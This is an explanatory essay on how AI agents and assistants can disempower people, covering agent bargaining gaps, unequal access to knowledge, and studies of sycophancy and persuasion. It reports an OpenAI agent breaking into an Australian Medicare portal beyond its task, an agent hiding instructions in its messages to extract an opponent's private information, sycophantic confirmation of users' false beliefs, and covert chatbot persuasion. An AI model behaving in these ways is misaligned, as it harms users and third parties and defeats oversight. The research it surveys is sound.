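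However, the division of the gains depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was. Buyers got 40% of the gains on average when both sides used OpenAI models, 50% when both used Google's, and 70% when both used Alibaba's Qwen models. The best Qwen model was highly capable, but it got only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' models. A better model from the same company could still help, as in Project Deal. When the seller used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, buyers using GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the gains, while those using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

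Liang and Xu also found that some instructions strongly affect how a deal is split. They gave each agent a number for how quickly a deal loses value with delay, and told both sides these numbers. The numbers explained 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. Anthropic's instruction to bargain aggressively in Project Deal made no significant difference, perhaps because it was much vaguer. A company that tests settings over thousands of negotiations could therefore gain an advantage over a customer who uses the same model.

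Having more participants can also widen the gap. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests agents in simulated commerce. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost 7.7 and 11.5 points when they moved from one-to-one bargaining to markets with many buyers and sellers. GPT-5.4 lost 1.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.7. Both open-weight models are fairly small, so this does not show how the best open-weight models would do.

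### A representative people never had

A weak agent may still be better than none. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, point out that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now serve mainly wealthy people. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and negotiate terms for everyone else. Agents could also strengthen groups such as tenants by finding people with the same complaint and helping them act together. Sharp and colleagues add that public agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out.

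Whether this is enough for the tenant depends on how the landlord uses his own agents. Suppose he used to charge everyone in her building $1,000 a month, because haggling with each household would have cost more in staff time than it brought in. Once an agent can do this for him, he negotiates every lease separately, and she ends up paying $1,060 even though she now has an agent too. She would be better off only if agents helped her more than they helped him.

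A stronger agent on the other side does not always cause harm. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people in a multi-party trading experiment could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that negotiated for them. Where delegates were available, people who chose not to use them gained more on average than people in the same games who did. Delegates tended to propose trades that created more value overall, and the trades that people proposed themselves improved too. The people who did not use delegates may have been better traders, but the result is evidence against the fear that delegates exploit everyone who lacks one. It carries over best to situations where a good proposal can benefit both sides, unlike a negotiation over rent alone, where the tenant loses whatever the landlord gains.

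People also need permission to use their agents. Pattison and colleagues report that online platforms block agents through terms of service and technical barriers, often in secret. They read Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity as a sign that US law is starting to require an agent to have the platform's authorisation as well as its user's. A company could then use its own agent while blocking its customers' agents. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to do so through an authorised agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms.

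### Remedies

Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called *universal basic agency*, which holds that justice entitles all citizens to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better agents or more of them. Governments could provide these agents or subsidise private ones, though relying on a single provider could make it hard to switch and weaken competition. Liang and Xu's results suggest that a fairly modest minimum standard for agents would prevent most of the worst contracts. Software that checks every deal against the client's limits before it becomes binding might do the same at less cost. But neither measure would help the tenant who pays $1,060, because that is below her limit.

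A marketplace could instead match agents of similar ability, or give both sides the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets. This would remove gaps like the one between Opus and Haiku. But a shared model can still favour one role, as Qwen favoured buyers, and the more experienced side can still choose better settings. Anyone willing to pay for a stronger agent would also have a reason to trade elsewhere. Matching seems most practical where an institution already controls the process, as in a rent mediation service that both sides must use.

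Disclosure is easier to introduce. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms to say how they treat agents. The tenant would then know she was negotiating with an agent, but not how good it was. She would learn little even from the model's name, since the same model can be a strong seller and a weak buyer. She would learn more from the rents that tenants in similar flats had agreed to, broken down by the agent they used.

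Agents could also follow shared rules of fair bargaining. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve their clients while reaching fair outcomes, and is considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. Suspicion is warranted because, in a separate study of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents led by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, one agent hid instructions in its messages to make its opponent reveal private information.

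A fair agent can get its client a worse result, though. Some of the cooperative agents in the book exchange accepted titles their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get a book. The tenant may be happy for her agent to follow the same rule if the landlord's agent does too, but if only hers follows it, she has weaker representation.

Societies already tolerate large differences in the lawyers people can afford, and Sharp and colleagues leave open whether agents should have to meet a stricter standard. The case for a stricter standard is strongest for necessities, such as housing and wages, and where small losses recur. Existing law handles such losses badly because they can build up over many transactions without any one of them being wrongful, and because nobody is likely to sue over $2.45.

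### Signs in a system design

Two sides can have unequal agents even when both use the same model, so an inspector also has to compare the agents' data, tools and settings, and how many agents each side has. Warning signs include one side being able to test its agent on thousands of past negotiations when the other cannot, and customers having to pay for a higher tier to get a better agent.

It also matters who chooses the agents. If the landlord supplies the tenant's agent for free, he controls how well it represents her and may be able to see the limit she has given it. She is better protected if she can bring her own agent and the landlord's system has to deal with it on the same terms.

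The person who loses will rarely find out from the deal itself, and Project Deal suggests that a satisfaction survey will not reveal the loss either. The operator can check with a *swap test*, which reruns a sample of past negotiations many times with the two sides' agents exchanged and the goods, price limits and instructions unchanged. The operator should also run the same agent on both sides, to separate the effect of the agents from the effect of bargaining position. A tenant cannot run these tests herself, so the system should give the records to an independent body that can run them, and let her reopen a deal if they show that her agent cost her a substantial amount.

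## Unequal access to knowledge

The tenant with the weaker agent will probably never notice what it costs her, but her landlord could find out, because he has the records of every negotiation. If she had those records too, she might switch agents or ask for a lower rent.

Discussions of AI and power often conflate four kinds of unequal knowledge. A courier who suddenly gets fewer orders may be unable to find out how the app allocates them (*opacity*). The company may track her all day while she sees almost nothing of what it does (*one-way observation*). Managers may trust the app's log over her account of a late delivery (*credibility*). The company may also have AI tools that find patterns in millions of deliveries, while she has no such tools (*unequal access to AI capability*). Publishing the allocation rules would reduce the opacity but do little about the other three.

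### Opacity

A system is opaque if the people it affects cannot find out or understand how it works. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and states may keep a system secret to protect it from competitors or to stop people gaming it. Most people lack the technical training to read code. A model may also be so complex that even its developers cannot follow how it reaches a result, because its calculations do not match the steps of human reasoning.

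Each source needs a different remedy. A court can order a company to reveal a secret rule, and a union can hire an engineer to read code. Neither remedy helps much with complexity, because the company has no simple explanation to give. Outsiders can still test a complex system, for example by giving it the records of two couriers who differ only in age and comparing the scores.

An incident in Australia shows how secrecy and scale can combine. Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament.

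| Period | Days | Who knew about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, then the agency that runs Medicare, but not yet the prime minister's office |

OpenAI's silence accounts for just under a third of those 92 days. For most of the time before that, the company does not seem to have known what its agent had done. It found out by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its warning then went to a public tip-off inbox, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

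OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. But the security hole was still there when the agency checked in September, so anyone else who found it could have used it for almost three months. The government now plans an AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That would shorten the 29 days, but the 54 would shrink only if companies also had a duty to check what their agents were doing.

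### One-way observation

Uber can see where its drivers go, which jobs they refuse and what each passenger pays, while a driver sees little beyond his own trips and pay. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes the same imbalance on freelance marketplaces. When a freelancer stops receiving invitations, the platform has the data to work out why, but she cannot tell whether clients want something else, demand has fallen, a change to her profile has deterred people, or the platform has lowered her ranking.

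Observation can be one-sided even when the rules are fully public. If a delivery company published its entire pay formula, it would still know the lowest fee each courier had ever accepted, while the couriers would know nothing comparable about the company. A system can also be opaque without observing anyone, as with a lottery machine in a sealed box.

Drivers can reduce the imbalance by pooling what they know. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built with a drivers' union in Colorado to estimate Uber's *take rate*, the share of the passenger's price that the company keeps. The union's bill on pay transparency had failed the year before. Some organisers thought legislators had found the companies' lobbyists more authoritative because the lobbyists could cite internal data.

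The researchers first suggested that drivers display a code that passengers could scan to enter what they had paid. Union members pointed out that a driver could lose his account over one passenger complaint. In the version they built, drivers log in through Argyle, a payroll-data service that can retrieve passenger prices from Uber.

The tool covered 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, and Uber's average take rate was 30%. Drivers who answered a survey guessed that Uber took 55% and thought 21% would be fair, while the actual figure in that comparison was 33%. Uber took more than they considered fair but much less than they believed, so its secrecy may have harmed its own reputation. The sample is small and came through a union. Calacci and colleagues also left out rides on which Uber lost money, which raises the average.

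The extremes were more useful to the campaign than the average. Organisers thought that rides on which Uber kept 80% or more had helped them argue for the bill, which became law in June 2024. The law requires companies to show, after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. It does not set minimum pay or limit the take rate. The researchers cannot trace any of its wording to their data.

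*New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that FairFare had grown to cover four million rides from over a thousand accounts by December 2025. In Seattle, drivers whom a platform has wrongly removed can claim compensation, but only if they can show their daily earnings for the previous 12 weeks. They can print a FairFare report and use it to make the claim. But FairFare depends on access to data that drivers do not control. When the researchers built the tool, they had to leave out Uber's rival Lyft because Argyle's Lyft data did not include passenger prices.

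### Credibility

People sometimes know what is wrong, but the people who make the decisions do not believe them. In Flint, Michigan, residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water after the city changed its supply in the 2010s. Officials dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. More information would not have helped the residents much, because the officials were the ones who did not understand the problem.

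Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) use this case in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* to introduce a theory by the philosopher Miranda Fricker. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice against their identity. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when society lacks the concepts for a group's experience, so people in that group struggle to understand it or explain it to others. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a woman could know that something was wrong at work but have no accepted way to name it in a complaint.

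Kay and colleagues describe four ways in which generative AI can add to these injustices. A model can repeat prejudices from its training data to a huge audience. People can use it to fabricate material that discredits a group, or they can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. A model can misrepresent experiences it has no adequate concepts for, as when an image generator gave feudal Japanese warriors broad American grins. It can also give people worse information because of who they are or what language they use. In one test, GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike on alleged Kurdish fighters when asked in Turkish than when asked in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. These examples involve models from 2023 and may not reflect current systems.

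Some companies use AI to search employees' documents and messages and suggest who is an expert on a topic, which can affect whose knowledge is treated as credible. Gausen, Mitra and Lindley (2024), in *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access*, warn that such a system might measure expertise by the number of documents someone has written. For example, Ana may have kept a company's payment software running for ten years, writing mostly code, while Ben has written forty slide decks about it. The system would list Ben as the expert. Colleagues might then ask him for advice, managers might see that people consult him, and he might speak for the payment software at the next reorganisation.

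Before the system arrived, the staff decided among themselves whom to trust on payments, and Ana could earn their trust by fixing things. Gausen and colleagues point out that a system can take this decision away from workers and leave them no way to contest it. *Ethical and Social Considerations in Automatic Expert Identification and People Recommendation* (2022) notes that being listed also has a drawback, because other people's questions take up an expert's time. Both papers are conceptual, and neither measures how often people like Ana lose out.

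Ana's case does not quite fit Fricker's definition, because nobody is prejudiced against her identity. The software reads slides better than code. The case would be closer if the software also read English better than Portuguese and therefore overlooked the whole Lisbon office, though there would still be no prejudice on anyone's part. Ana has lost standing either way, so whether her case meets the definition matters little for judging the system.

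### Unequal access to AI capability

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was much better at hacking software than its predecessors. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found a real improvement in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

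The restriction created a gap between organisations that had the model and those that did not. That same month, while concern about Mythos grew in the industry, Australia's financial regulator threatened action against companies with poor control of cybersecurity threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). A small insurer without the model would have had to meet the same standard as a bank that could use it to search its own code.

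Whether the restriction disempowered that insurer depends on the alternative. The insurer may well have been safer than if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, because criminals could then have used it too, and they need only one flaw that the insurer has not yet fixed. But it was worse off than it would have been under a programme that also included small insurers. Even without access, it would have gained some of the same protection if a selected organisation had found a flaw in software they both used and the software's maker had sent a fix to all customers.

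The gap was also short, since in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Safety best justifies unequal access when the restriction has an end date or a condition for ending it, and when someone outside the company can question who gets access. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues observe in *The AI Power Disparity Index* that the capacity to develop AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. These companies therefore decide who may use a dangerous model first, however good their reasons are.

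### Why patients can know less and keep control

Unequal knowledge does not always disempower people. Most people who see a good doctor come away with more control over their lives, even though the doctor still knows far more than they do.

A simple calculation shows why. Let $\theta$ be a fact the patient does not know, such as which of two illnesses she has, and let $u$ be the value of an outcome by her own standards. Her loss is

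$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a u(a,\theta)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[u(\hat a,\theta)\right],$$

where $a$ ranges over the treatments open to her and $\hat a$ is the one she gets. Suppose the two illnesses are equally likely, each has its own cure, and a cure is worth 1. If she has to guess, she has a 50% chance of a cure, and her loss is 0.5. If a doctor who knows the answer picks the right treatment, her loss is zero, although she is as ignorant as before. If a surgeon who earns more by operating always operates, and only one of the illnesses needs surgery, her loss is 0.5 again.

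So the loss depends on how the better-informed party uses its knowledge. A kind doctor would bring the loss to zero, but the patient would then depend on his kindness, and republican theorists object to benevolent masters for the same reason. Patients have firmer protection because the law requires doctors to take proper care of them, they can get a second opinion, and normally nobody may operate on them without their consent.

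These protections can fail. Nadine Montgomery, a Scottish woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because the obstetrician thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. Montgomery could have kept control over the birth without medical training if her obstetrician had told her about the risk.

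Unequal knowledge becomes a loss of control when three conditions hold together:

1. The missing knowledge bears on a choice the person could make or a claim she could bring, or the other party can use what it knows about her to worsen her options.
2. The better-informed party can withhold the knowledge, or use it against her, without having to answer for it.
3. She cannot get the knowledge in time, or the help of someone who has it and is on her side.

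Montgomery's case met all three conditions. She could have chosen a caesarean, her obstetrician was following a practice that the courts had until then largely left to doctors, and she had no reason to seek a second opinion about a risk she had not heard of. The conditions are usually also met when a courier does not know how the app ranks her. The ranking affects which shifts are worth working, the company can keep its method secret, and no other company can tell her how the software works.

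AI can weaken a patient's protections without anyone intending it. Kay and colleagues cite work by Giorgia Pozzi on software that predicts a patient's risk of opioid misuse. A patient whom the software wrongly flags may seek a second opinion, but if the second doctor consults the same score, that opinion isn't independent of the first.

### The right to an explanation

The EU tries to narrow the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because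 of an automated credit assessment.

The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. The company may be able to meet this requirement by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result, but handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

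The ruling directly addresses two of Burrell's sources of opacity. A court can examine information that a company keeps secret, and an explanation has to make sense to someone without technical training. The ruling does less about complexity, because a company may be able to report that a higher income would have changed the score without being able to explain why the model gives income that weight.

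Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for a further right, although the Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. When an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including some that allocate work or assess credit, the affected person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This matters where a human formally makes the decision, because the GDPR provision mainly concerns decisions that software makes alone.

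Suppose three couriers ask why they are getting fewer orders, and each receives a true and clear answer. The first learns that a GPS fault placed her on the wrong side of the river, so the app marked her late. The second learns that she refused too many long trips. The third learns that the company now favours newcomers. Only the first has found a mistake, and the explanation helps her only if someone is obliged to correct it. The second can get her orders back by doing what the company wants, so the explanation may increase the company's power over her. The third can do nothing with the answer except look for other work.

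In the formula, an explanation reduces the loss only if it leads to a better action. Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *Through the Looking-Glass* that people can see into a system without gaining knowledge they can act on. Calacci and colleagues call data disclosure "largely toothless" without people to analyse the data, monitor the company and enforce the rules. Whether a right to human review makes effective action possible depends on whether the reviewer can change the result. This issue is part of a later form of disempowerment, a role or appeal without real control.

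An explanation can still be worth having when its recipient cannot act on it alone. If two hundred couriers compare the explanations they receive and find that the company favours newcomers, they can take the pattern to a union, a journalist or a court. Kim and colleagues argue that nobody can hold an organisation accountable until someone can describe what it did. Wang argues, more practically, that a reviewer cannot assess a decision that nobody can trace. Useful records would link each change in a worker's ranking to its date, the type of job and the work available at the time.

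Operators object that people who know the rules will game them. Wang notes that EU rules on online platforms partly accommodate this objection by requiring platforms to explain their main ranking criteria but not details that would allow manipulation. The objection is strong for fraud detection, where a thief could use the rules to avoid getting caught, but weaker for a fee formula, where "gaming" may just mean that couriers choose the better-paid trips.

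### Signs in a system design

An inspector can list the important facts in a system and record who can see each one, and when. For the hypothetical delivery company, the result might look like this:

| What there is to know | Company | Courier | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: her location, refusals and score | Continuously | Her score, once a week | If she shares it |
| Data: what the customer paid | At once | Never | If a court orders it |
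| Rules: how the app sets fees and allocates orders | Before each change | Only from her results | If a court orders it |
| Errors: known faults in the app, such as bad GPS data | When a test reveals them | Never | Never |
| Errors: a mistake in her own record | When someone checks | If she notices and asks | If she complains |

Some gaps in the table are not a problem. The courier doesn't need to see a customer's past orders, and the company has good reason to hide its fraud checks. A gap is a warning sign when it meets the three conditions, as the gap about faults does. A courier who knew that the app was recording false locations could take screenshots and challenge her late marks.

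Timing can matter as much as access. Colorado's law requires companies to show drivers the passenger's price after the ride, which helps them judge a month of work but comes too late for them to refuse that trip. For errors, the inspector should separately measure how long the operator takes to discover a fault and how long it then takes to tell the people affected. In the Medicare case, those delays were 54 and 29 days. An operator can measure both in advance by planting a harmless fault and recording who hears of it and when.

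The inspector should check credibility separately, because a courier may have all the right information and still lose every dispute. The inspector can take past disputes in which independent evidence, such as a restaurant's camera, later showed who was right, and count how often the company first believed its own log over a courier who was telling the truth. The inspector can also check what AI tools each side can use on the records, since raw data is little use to a courier who cannot analyse it.

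## Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

Suppose a courier who cannot analyse her own records asks a chatbot to do it. The records show a GPS fault, but the chatbot agrees with her suspicion that a manager has been marking her late out of spite. Although she has all the data, she now understands her situation less well than before. If she sends the manager an angry message that the chatbot drafted, she may lose work over something the manager never did.

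Sharma and colleagues define *situational disempowerment* as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit those values. The definition takes her circumstances as given, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on what matters to him is more empowered in this sense than a millionaire whose advisers all deceive him.

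The paper's example is a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort his beliefs by convincing him that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. If he knows about the species and cares about them, the assistant might still pressure him, without his noticing, into putting economic needs first, so that his value judgement would no longer be his own. Even if his beliefs and priorities stayed the same, his action would be distorted if he was short of time, asked the assistant to write his public comment, and submitted a text that misstated his view. An assistant that used the same means to turn a supporter of the project against it would disempower him just as much, because the definition does not depend on whether the forest should be cleared.

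A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in one of these directions, so the baseline is the same person before the conversation. However, Sharma and colleagues' rating scale also counts an assistant's failure to correct a user's existing mistake. That user is no worse informed than before, and has lost something only compared with a conversation in which the assistant corrected her.

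Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the study mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will lead to one of these distortions. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, whose control over a patient's treatment creates this potential even if the doctor always serves the patient's interests. They count disempowerment as *actualised* when the user shows signs of it, such as acting on a false belief or telling the assistant that they regret taking its advice.

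### The Claude.ai study

The researchers randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude on its consumer website, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model discarded conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from statistics and from summaries of similar conversations.

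The table combines figures from the paper with those in Anthropic's own summary of it.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

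A conversation is rated severe for beliefs if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion, and severe for actions if the user handed over many decisions in several areas of life. Such cases are rare, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates also differ greatly by topic. The paper reports moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%), around 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development.

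These rates are less certain than their decimals suggest. To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations in seven categories, which gave 350 ratings. The classifier's rating matched the person's exactly in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level unless the person's rating was "severe".

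Small errors also matter a lot when the thing measured is rare. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, that would add about 1,100 false cases, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule that out. The screening model also made errors in the other direction. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for at least one distortion. The researchers checked the ratings for actualised distortion least, because they adjusted the instructions until the results fitted a handful of known examples.

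A single transcript does not show what the person believed before the conversation, whether she followed the advice afterwards, or how she later felt about it. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures for actualised distortion as a likely lower bound. That is reasonable only if few conversations are wrongly counted as distortion, and users who write fiction or role-play with a chatbot could easily cause such errors.

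Anthropic was also studying its own product. It employed two of the four researchers, its model rated the conversations, and outsiders cannot inspect the transcripts. The company had a commercial reason to find little harm, although it published unflattering results. It also released the rating instructions so that others could run the same test on other assistants, which may have quite different rates.

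### How the distortions arise

Distorted beliefs most often came from *sycophancy*, which means excessive agreement or flattery. Claude rarely made up facts in these conversations. A user described a suspicion, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user built on the confirmation. In some severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised stalking. For value judgements, users repeatedly asked whether they or someone else was in the wrong, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. For actions, Claude usually wrote a complete script. Some users asked for one romantic message after another, and Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending.

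Some users who sent such messages regretted it immediately and felt that the words were not their own. Most users who acted on false beliefs continued to hold them, even after losing money or relationships.

Sharma and colleagues also rated four *amplifying factors*, which are not disempowering themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. *Authority projection* means treating the AI as a superior judge, *attachment* means having a strong emotional bond with it, *reliance and dependency* means needing it to function from day to day, and *vulnerability* covers distress, isolation and crisis. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and severe authority projection, the rarest, in about 1 in 3,900. Both potential and actualised disempowerment mostly became more common as these factors became more severe. The method may explain part of this pattern, because the same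 model rated everything from the same text. For example, a user's statement that "you know better than me" is evidence of both authority projection and delegated judgement.

Anthropic's summary describes users as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude obliges. Users did usually ask for the verdicts and scripts, but someone in a crisis who asks "am I wrong?" does not choose how the assistant replies, and the reply makes a difference.

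The best evidence for that comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. A randomly chosen group got a chatbot that endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial systems did. People in this group rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people whose chatbot was not sycophantic. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, yet they trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

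Sycophantic replies may have this effect partly because they leave out the other party. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. But nobody established who was right in these quarrels. Both groups also talked to a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the blunter chatbot making people doubt themselves.

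Sycophancy was widespread among the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. When given 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks felt good in the moment but grew less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

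Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked what they should do, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic more often when users pushed back. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship cases, and the new model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, though other changes between the two models may have contributed. The rates from December 2025 may therefore be too high for newer models.

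### Approval now and regret later

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users had sent a message and regretted it, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief.

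This matters because developers use human ratings in training. They often build a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the assistant to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies made little difference to how often they were disempowering, so training with that model would not have fixed the problem.

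The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the reasons. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models improved, people may also have had fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

### Experiments on persuasion

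Sycophantic assistants tell people what they already think. Researchers have also tested how well AI can change people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a test with real money, an AI increased the amount people gave to a charity from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

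The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic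 income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, covert argument had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

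Covert persuasion failed partly because it seldom happened. Four in ten people in that group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about the economy. When the topic did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them did not change their minds more. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

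The lasting difference is probably smaller than the gap between 1 and 21 points. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that much of it would fade. A company could also go further than this deliberately restrained instruction, for example by training its model to be persuasive, though Velez and colleagues expect that more forceful attempts would be easier to detect.

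The experiment is reassuring about covert political steering through a chatbot's instructions, but much less so about personal advice. The covert chatbot had to find openings for a subject that users rarely raised, then argue against their views. People who ask about their relationships raise the subject themselves, may discuss it for dozens of messages, and often want the assistant to agree.

### When persuasion becomes distortion

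A change of opinion is not in itself a distortion. If the man in the forest example wrongly believes that the site is scrubland, an assistant that uses good evidence to persuade him otherwise makes his beliefs more accurate. The 21 points measure how far people's opinions moved, but not whether they became more accurate.

To tell the difference, we have to look at how the persuasion worked. Persuasion distorts beliefs when it relies on falsehoods or on omitting facts that would have changed the person's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether people thought their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate. Listeners' judgement therefore offers little protection, and much depends on how the developer and operator train and instruct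 the AI.

Conversely, beliefs can become distorted without anyone changing their mind. The courier already suspected her manager, and the chatbot only made her surer.

Covert persuasion with true arguments is a harder case. Suppose a user learns that the operator instructed her assistant to promote basic income, checks the assistant's arguments, and still agrees with them. The way she came to her belief doesn't make it less accurate. But she has reason to complain of unchecked power, because the operator steered her without her knowledge and could do the same on another subject.

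### Which values are someone's own

Facts can show whether a belief is accurate, but not whether a value judgement is authentic. Sharma and colleagues address this by defining values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences. They hold that people must discover these principles for themselves, so even a well-meaning assistant risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

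This does not fully answer the objection, because lasting principles also change, often through conversation. Suppose the man in the forest example says a year later that he still puts jobs before the forest. The assistant may have overridden his values or helped him discover them, and the transcript would look the same either way.

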